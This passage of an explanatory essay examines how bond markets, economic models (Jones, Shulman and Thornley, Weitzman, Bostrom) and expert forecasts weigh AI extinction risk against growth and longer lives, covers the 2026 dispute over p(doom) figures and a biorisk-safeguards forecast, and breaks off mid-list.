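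Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models, which stay on their makers' computers, but rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Theories in which all AI progress moves yields in the same direction can't explain this difference.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields could fall even as growth expectations rise, because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this in the price of insurance against a US default, which barely changed around the releases.

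They also discuss two explanations based on inequality. In a 2026 model by Maresca, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. In Caballero's model, the gains go to wealthy households that save most of what they receive. Chow and colleagues played down inequality in 2023, arguing that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the rich. That argument fails if the people who get rich aren't the ones who set the price of safe bonds.

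The study is fairly good evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but poor evidence of what they expect. Yields could have fallen because investors came to expect slower growth, a lower risk of extinction, or a boom whose profits go to a few people.

### Why prices may not show fear of extinction

Comparing the prices of two bonds that pay out on the same date may help separate these explanations, but it can't measure the fear of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary US bonds with ones that protect against inflation. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio the same. The ratio depends only on futures in which money still matters. It did move for long-dated bonds, so a change in the chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation.

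The effect of extinction risk on the level of real interest rates may also be too small to detect. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI would add about 0.04 percentage points to the real rate, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005. The difference between these two effects is about a third of the average fall in yields around a model release. A 1% risk every year, which comes to 26% over 30 years, would add only one percentage point.

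Fear of a catastrophe that left survivors could instead lower bond yields, because people who expect hard times save for them, often in government bonds. If investors thought AI might kill a tenth of humanity, their saving could push yields down, and an economist using the Ramsey rule might wrongly conclude that they were not worried.

Markets normally correct such errors because investors can profit from them. Chow and colleagues estimated that if real interest rates were three percentage points too low, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against long-term US government bonds. This gives anyone who expects explosive growth a strong incentive to trade, but someone who expects extinction gains only if other investors come to share that fear early enough for the winnings to be spent. Chow and colleagues think this exception matters only if AI takes over very suddenly and investors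 are slow to anticipate it.

They point out that such a person could instead borrow now and spend the money, which benefits them whether or not market prices ever come to reflect their view. The gain is small if their fears are moderate. Someone who comes to believe in a 1% yearly risk of extinction should be willing to pay about one percentage point more in interest on a loan. Most people already borrow at considerably more than one percentage point above the government's rate, so few would borrow because of this belief, and bond yields would hardly change.

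## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

Bond yields provide little evidence of how likely investors think extinction is. Economists have also asked how high a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth or much longer lives.

### The highest acceptable risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put both extremes into one calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can adopt an AI which would speed up growth for good but has a one-time chance, δ, of killing everyone immediately. V0 is the total welfare the society can expect without the AI, and V1 is its welfare with the AI if people survive. Jones counts the welfare of the dead as zero, so the expected welfare from adopting the AI is (1 − δ) × V1. The highest acceptable risk, δ*, makes this equal to V0:

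(1 − δ*) × V1 = V0, so δ* = 1 − V0/V1

If the AI would double welfare, the society should accept a risk of up to 50%. If it would raise welfare by only 5%, the limit is just under 5%.

The answer therefore depends on how much welfare people get from growth. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, while with a function that levels off, each doubling adds less than the one before. In the Ramsey rule, γ, the aversion to uneven consumption, is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

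Jones fits both functions to the value Americans place on their lives. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year. That is about six times what the average American consumes in a year. If c is consumption and today's average is 1, the functions are:

Logarithmic: u = 6 + ln c

Levelling off: u = 7 − 1/c

Both utility functions equal 6 at today's consumption, and an extra dollar is worth the same today in both. But the second can never exceed 7, so under it the average American already has six-sevenths of the most welfare that consumption could provide.

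Jones discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half for the ordinary risk of dying and half for impatience (net of births). He assumes growth of 2% a year without the AI and 10% with it. Adding up the discounted welfare of all future years gives these totals.

| Utility | V0 | V1 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6/0.02 + 0.02/0.02² = 350 | 6/0.02 + 0.10/0.02² = 550 | 36% |
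| Levelling off | 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 | 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342 | 4.9% |

Jones reports 35% for the first case because he sets γ at 1.01 instead of exactly 1. The same growth raises welfare by 57% with logarithmic utility but by only 5% when utility levels off. If γ is 3, utility levels off even faster and the limit falls to 1.9%.

If utility levels off as consumption grows, an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would raise the limit on acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to only 7.1%. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

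### An AI that people can switch off

Jones also considers a risk that builds up for as long as the AI runs. Suppose the AI produces 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction. People should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, ten being the growth rate divided by the risk. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so the risk eventually outweighs the benefit of more growth.

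With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises from six to ten times consumption only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 33%. With the utility function that levels off, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should never switch the AI on, whichever utility function describes them, because a year of life is already worth six times annual consumption and the threshold falls to five. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of explosive growth to none. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

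Poorer people would accept more risk. For someone who consumes half as much as the average American, the utility function that levels off makes a year of life worth only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. She would gain from running the AI for a while at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, a risk the average American should refuse. A country's choice could therefore depend heavily on whose welfare its government considers.

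### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that can produce 10% growth might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3.

Extra years of life have this effect because their value doesn't level off in the model. A person who already has plenty gains little from more consumption, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other. Jones describes longer lives and extinction as "in the same units", since both change life expectancy.

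The LEAP experts expect far less than a doubling of lifespan. Even with rapid AI progress, their median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was about a fifth above today's. Lengthening life by a fifth in Jones's model, from 100 years to 120, gives a limit of about 13%. Even that limit is too high, because in the model the improvement starts at once instead of arriving over 75 years.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the limit. If the AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years, a lower discount rate cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the limit approaches zero as discounting disappears. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%. The birth rate stays the same in the model, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting the additional lives account for most of the total welfare. Jones gives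 a simpler example in which the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and someone who adds up all welfare equally would accept a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

Few people who worry about extinction would accept that trade. Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends everything that later generations would have done. Adding that loss would lower the models' limits on acceptable risk.

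### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts with COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans and led them to give up nearly 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000). Jones counts only the value people place on their own lives.

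In his baseline, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each amount spent equal to one year's GDP halves the removable risk that is left. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
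| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra population of today's size | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from zero to 2%. The best share to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1% in 65% of them.

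The baseline result doesn't fit the paper's figures. The model uses average consumption of about $56,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $88,000. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the equation in the March 2025 version includes ten years of progress on safety but only one year of lost consumption. Including the cost in all ten years is equivalent to dividing the initial risk by ten. The best share to spend would then be zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Large spending would still make sense for someone who accepted the 5% median from the surveys of AI researchers, but Jones's claim that even a 1% risk justifies it would fail unless safety spending worked better than he assumes.

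### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are much more hopeful about what money can do. They consider a ten-year program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government up to $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and value the result as a US agency would value a road safety measure:

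1. At least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
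5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, which makes the benefit to them about $517 billion.

The program therefore passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation leaves out benefits to foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider an effect of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that figure, a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs when future Americans are included.

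Shulman and Thornley wanted an argument that governments could use without accepting longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in decisions today. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should make enormous sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. They argue that voters would never accept this but already accept cost-benefit analysis.

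The weak point is the estimate that the program would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and judging that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't measure the effect of any policy. On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 points, and the program would fail the test.

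The program is also mostly about pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the method used to evaluate the program, the benefits to living Americans would cover that cost if the spending lowered the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. This is a strong case for modest spending on AI safety, but it can't justify spending the shares of GDP in Jones's paper.

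### When the worst cases dominate the sum

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that this sum can be infinite when losses have a fat-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are unlikely but their probability shrinks only slowly as the losses grow. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". He argued that fat tails are normal for unprecedented events, because people have too little data to know how widely the outcomes could vary, and this uncertainty makes the extremes more likely.

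The function 7 − 1/c illustrates the theorem. Suppose climate change has a 1% chance of halving consumption, a 0.5% chance of cutting it to a quarter, a 0.25% chance of cutting it to an eighth, and so on forever. Each further halving is half as likely but does more than twice as much harm, so it adds a little more to the expected loss than the one before. The total expected loss is infinite, and a government that took this literally would give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

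The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the expected loss is infinite only if losses can grow without limit and their probability distribution has a fat tail. He argued that the theorem therefore applies only in limited circumstances.

One reason to side with Nordhaus is that the function makes life worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. The infinite loss comes entirely from this implausible part of the curve. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas of his approach than to its technical details. Limiting how bad the worst outcome can be makes the sum finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is.

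Jones's models limit the possible loss, because extinction reduces welfare to zero and no further. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, which is large but leaves room for other priorities. The theorem doesn't apply to AI under these assumptions, so the probability of extinction still matters.

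The dismal theorem could apply if future generations counted without limit, or if AI could cause suffering far worse than extinction. Jones's result that infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction is the same theorem in reverse, with an unlimited gain in place of an unlimited loss. Both results come from a utility function with no limit at one end, which is a good reason to distrust any argument that relies on such a function.

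### Deaths during a delay

A society can also wait while researchers make AI safer, but Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out this option. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to Jones's model. After Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, some pauses that had looked pointless turned out to be worthwhile in the model.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) examines how long to wait before building superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. He points out that 170,000 of them die every day. Superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, so delaying it could also lead to deaths. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

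He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that this would rise to about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction were below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. This is Jones's formula with years of life in place of welfare. The limit falls to 33% if AI adds only 20 years, and to about 44% if it adds all 1,360 but people discount the future by 3% a year.

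Bostrom's limits are much higher than Jones's mainly because extra years of life lose little value in Bostrom's models. He assumes people care less about each additional year, but he uses a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics, while Jones uses 2 or 3 for consumption. Bostrom notes that few people would accept an even chance of doubling their remaining years or dying immediately. His limit would fall to 50% only if a life of 1,400 years were worth just twice as much as one of 40.

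### How long to wait

In the timing model, the risk starts at p0 and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. People face a yearly chance of death m0 before superintelligence (1/40) and m1 afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that maximizes expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If this is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of waiting would then lower the risk by roughly two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom would otherwise have lived for centuries. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is therefore eight months.

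The next table shows some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without discounting.

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk starts at 20%, no discounting | Starts at 20%, 3% discounting | Starts at 50%, no discounting | Starts at 50%, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years |
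| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

It makes sense to delay launching AI the longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. Rapid improvement soon makes AI safe enough to launch, and if safety isn't improving at all, there is no reason to wait unless the risk is too high ever to accept.

The short waits depend partly on an assumption that overstates the harm from delay. A constant 2.5% yearly chance of death gives people an average of 40 more years, but it would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the population. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than in the model. If the formula used the actual death rate and 10%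 yearly progress on safety, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6%. The best wait from a starting risk of 20% would then be around ten years instead of eight months.

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one example, that system is five years away and safety improves slowly until then. The best pause after that is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. He advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Old, sick and poor people would generally benefit from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time to wait.

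### Answers to Bostrom

Most of the criticism is about what Bostrom leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that many living people, himself included, care about future generations, and that the models don't account for this. He also doubts that people would accept anything like these risks for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

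Bostrom says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. When commenters on the forum LessWrong raised similar objections to the paper, he added that he wouldn't defend its moral standpoint as the correct one. He considers it one part of a fuller view, and argues that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

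This choice affects the result more than any other. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed the danger of AI against other threats to humanity's survival, and found that it could easily be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. If those other threats were smaller, the acceptable risk from AI would be even lower. Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley quote, puts the existential risk over the next century at about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, or about 0.03% a year combined. If that danger were the only reason not to wait, and safety research removed 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk from AI fell to about 0.3%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 40 years.

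Another commenter pointed out that the models contain only three outcomes: ordinary life, a very long life and death. AI might instead leave most people permanently powerless against whoever controls it. Such a future would have less welfare than V1, and perhaps less than zero, so including it would lower the acceptable risk.

Others questioned whether superintelligence is the only route to longer lives. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, could slow aging, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, and calculates some cases in which death rates fall before launch. In one of them, with a low discount rate and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is almost 15 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and the decision whether to wait depends heavily on that.

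### What the models take as given

None of these models estimates the risk of extinction, and estimates from different groups fall on both sides of Jones's limit of 4.9%. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% supports adopting the AI. The AI researchers' median of 5% makes the choice nearly even, and their mean of 16% is clearly against adoption, but both of these figures include disempowerment, which the formula leaves out.

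The models also assume that one decision-maker controls when AI arrives. A pause in one country might move the work to a less careful country or into secret military programs. Bostrom lists these dangers and adds that computing power could build up during a pause and make later progress more sudden. Waiting could therefore increase the risk, but in his formula waiting can only reduce the risk or leave it unchanged.

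The least certain input is how quickly delay makes AI safer. Bostrom tries values from zero to 99% a year because nobody has measured this rate, and measuring it would require a way to tell how dangerous a superintelligence is before anyone uses it. With a starting risk of 50% and a 3% discount rate, a government would wait four years if it believed safety research removed half of the remaining risk each year, and 29 years if it believed the research removed 1%. If it believed the research removed none, it would never launch.

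## Whether these probabilities can guide policy

The economic models need a probability of extinction as an input, and in September 2026 a public dispute began over whether anyone can supply one. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he added that he considers the risk from present models low and worries instead about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

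The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, but he also said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. In October Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist gives it. Huang sees virtually no chance of extinction by 2030. Hinton answered that nobody can calculate that probability either, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

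Hinton has described such figures as gut feelings and says he gives them to convey that the risk is serious. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he compares AI to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. But whether 10% is too high depends on the alternatives. A badly injured person might board the bus if it were the only way to reach a hospital, and Bostrom sees superintelligence this way.

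The estimates that circulated that autumn were also of different probabilities. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without a stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these two figures with Hubinger's would not produce an estimate of any of the three probabilities.

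### No past cases and no theory

The most detailed argument against using such numbers in policy is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which predates the dispute by two years. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, a reliable theory, or a good forecasting record. They think all three fail for extinction from AI. They object only to using such forecasts in public policy, not to researchers making them or companies using them.

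Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have used the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project supports them, because its two camps relied on different historical comparisons and reached estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150.

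This objection shows that the estimates are unreliable, not that the risk is low. Governments plan for nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to extrapolate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

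Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project faced a similar problem in 1942, when they asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses the episode to argue that those who warn about AI must bring stronger evidence. The episode could equally support requiring AI developers to show that their systems are safe, since the physicists did their calculation before the test. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and the example doesn't settle whether AI development or restrictions on it should wait until someone can.

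The mathematician Klainerman criticizes one step in the argument for danger, the idea that AI will keep improving itself without human help. He compares this to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of the parts of a cell but haven't made them sustain one another. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, major improvements that need new ideas will still come from humans, and he objects to sweeping predictions made with unwarranted certainty.

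His own expectation is also a forecast, and it has no better theory behind it. Hubinger says that self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected. Evidence can reduce this disagreement, because companies can measure how much of their research AI systems complete unaided. The complaint about certainty also fits some warnings better than others, since someone who puts the risk at just over 10% still thinks survival much more likely than extinction.

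Other critics want a specific account of how AI would cause extinction. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. He points out that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies. Nate Soares replies that a superintelligent system would find methods nobody has thought of.

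Soares may be right, but his reply makes the claim almost impossible to test, because closing off any particular route wouldn't count against it. Xing's standard is easier to meet for a single route, such as an engineered disease, than for "doom" as a whole.

### Track records for rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record isn't enough reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk without a full explanation, although people often trust good forecasters this way. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

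They also argue that forecasters can exaggerate rare risks without anyone noticing. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability. A second does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They answer different sets of questions, covering events of every probability. An examiner would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing that the first forecaster is better using the Brier score, or a hundred million using the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

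Those numbers are large because most of the questions concern events that aren't rare, and because the forecasters answer different questions. A better test would ask both forecasters the same thousand questions about events less likely than 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 1%, about five of the events would happen, whereas the second forecaster's answers would imply ten. That difference would be fair evidence that the second forecaster exaggerates. Researchers could therefore check whether people overstate rare risks in general. They would need far more questions to check estimates near one in a million, and even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the skill carries over to AI.

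Scoring rules may also encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think that someone with only a vague range in mind will therefore choose a number towards its upper end. For example, the best answer for a forecaster who finds 0.1% and 10% equally plausible is the mean, 5.05%, which is about half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one.

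They list this among the reasons why estimates may be inflated, along with who chooses to work on AI or to forecast it. But 5.05% is the correct overall probability for someone with those beliefs. If she faced many such situations, and the risk was 0.1% in half of them and 10% in the other half, about one in 20 would end in disaster. However, "5%" alone doesn't show that she is undecided between two very different views. A government that knew this would have good reason to pay for research into which view is right.

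The essay advises readers who want to use the XPT's numbers anyway to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts'. That advice looked better in 2024 than it does now, because the two groups have since proved about equally accurate on the questions with known answers.

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay with a new preface, where they say today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They want policymakers to understand that p(doom) estimates, unlike almost all the other numerical forecasts policymakers see, don't come from a validated model or method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

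### Who has to justify what

The last part of the objection is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, especially when the policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download would hurt the businesses and researchers who rely on them. Supporters of such limits therefore have to defend their estimates, and opponents don't have to prove that the risk is small.

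Grace replies, in defense of the AI Impacts survey, that policy rests on guesses whether or not anyone states them. A minister who leaves AI unregulated is also acting on a guess about how dangerous it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would increase the risk.

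This objection doesn't refute the principle about freedom, because the principle concerns who must give reasons, not which outcome is likelier. But the principle doesn't clearly favor the developers. People who never agreed to a risk of death could also demand a justification from whoever imposes it, as Häggström does when he asks for the consent of most of the world's population. Each side can accuse the other of acting on a belief that reasonable people reject.

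Another reader of the essay raised a more practical problem. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which requires an estimate of what would happen without the policy. Asteroids would arrive whatever people did, so the risk without any defense is clear. Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. It is unclear which of these efforts a forecaster should leave out when estimating the risk without a policy.

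A low p(doom) may therefore already assume that governments will act, as one of Hanania's readers pointed out. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of strict regulation, which would lower the risk from 10% to 1%. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. A government that decided not to regulate because 2.8% seemed tolerable would face a risk of 10%. A high estimate can also mislead, because someone who expects governments to do nothing will give one even if she thinks a few simple rules would remove most of the danger.

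Williams's 70% is more useful for guiding policy than Hubinger's 10%, whatever its accuracy, because it comes with an assumption about policy. It would be even more useful with a second figure for a world with regulation.

### When the exact number matters

Another of Hanania's readers argued that we should respond to a 2% chance of extinction much as we would to a 17% chance, by making the risk many times smaller. This is right for cheap precautions. Under Shulman and Thornley's method, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worth the cost if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one chance in 50,000, and someone who believes either estimate could easily accept that it would.

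The probability can change the decision whether to build advanced AI at all. A government that used Jones's limit of 4.9% would go ahead if the risk were 2% and refuse if it were 17%. Officials could therefore work out the probability at which the best choice changes, then ask only whether the risk is above or below it. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might still place the risk on the same side of that point.

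Many people don't use the numbers this carefully. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which baffled experts. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. For signaling concern, they prefer the one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, because it contained no percentage, though they disagree with it.

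Harford adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides helping someone decide, such as attracting attention or building a reputation. He also doubts that a correct number would be enough to guide a decision. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. But they hadn't considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes, laptops or game consoles, so they wouldn't have known what to build even if their forecast had been perfect. Similarly, a government that knew the true p(doom) still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered disease, a sudden seizure of power or a slow loss of control. Harford suspects that swapping estimates may be a way to avoid serious conversations about regulation.

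### A forecast that compares policies

Forecasts of a narrower harm can avoid some of these problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

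| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a test of virology problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models on their own computers and prevent users from tricking those models into ignoring their restrictions. The other is a law requiring makers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

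The last two rows show that the safeguards lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. An epidemic in this study kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes the safeguards worth at least $8.5 billion a year. If the experts had overstated every probability tenfold, the safeguards would still be worth at least $850 million a year. This calculation would not be possible if the experts had said only that AI probably will or probably won't cause an epidemic.

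Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Officials who had planned around the 0.3% would have been relying on an already outdated view of AI. The 1.5% remained usable because it was the experts' estimate for the case in which AI matched the top virologists.

However, nobody has checked that belief. The risk is supposed to rise fivefold because AI can solve virology problems in a test, but growing and spreading a virus takes much more than that. The 0.4% is also for both safeguards together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. That matters because keeping models closed is the kind of burdensome limit Narayanan and Kapoor object to, while checking DNA orders affects far fewer people.

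### One decision, four rules

Even people who agree on the evidence need a rule for turning it into a choice. An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A government must decide what to do about a company that is ready to build superintelligence. If all goes well, the system will prevent 5 million deaths from disease each year. If it goes badly, it will kill all 8 billion people. The government has three options:

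- Allow the company to start now.
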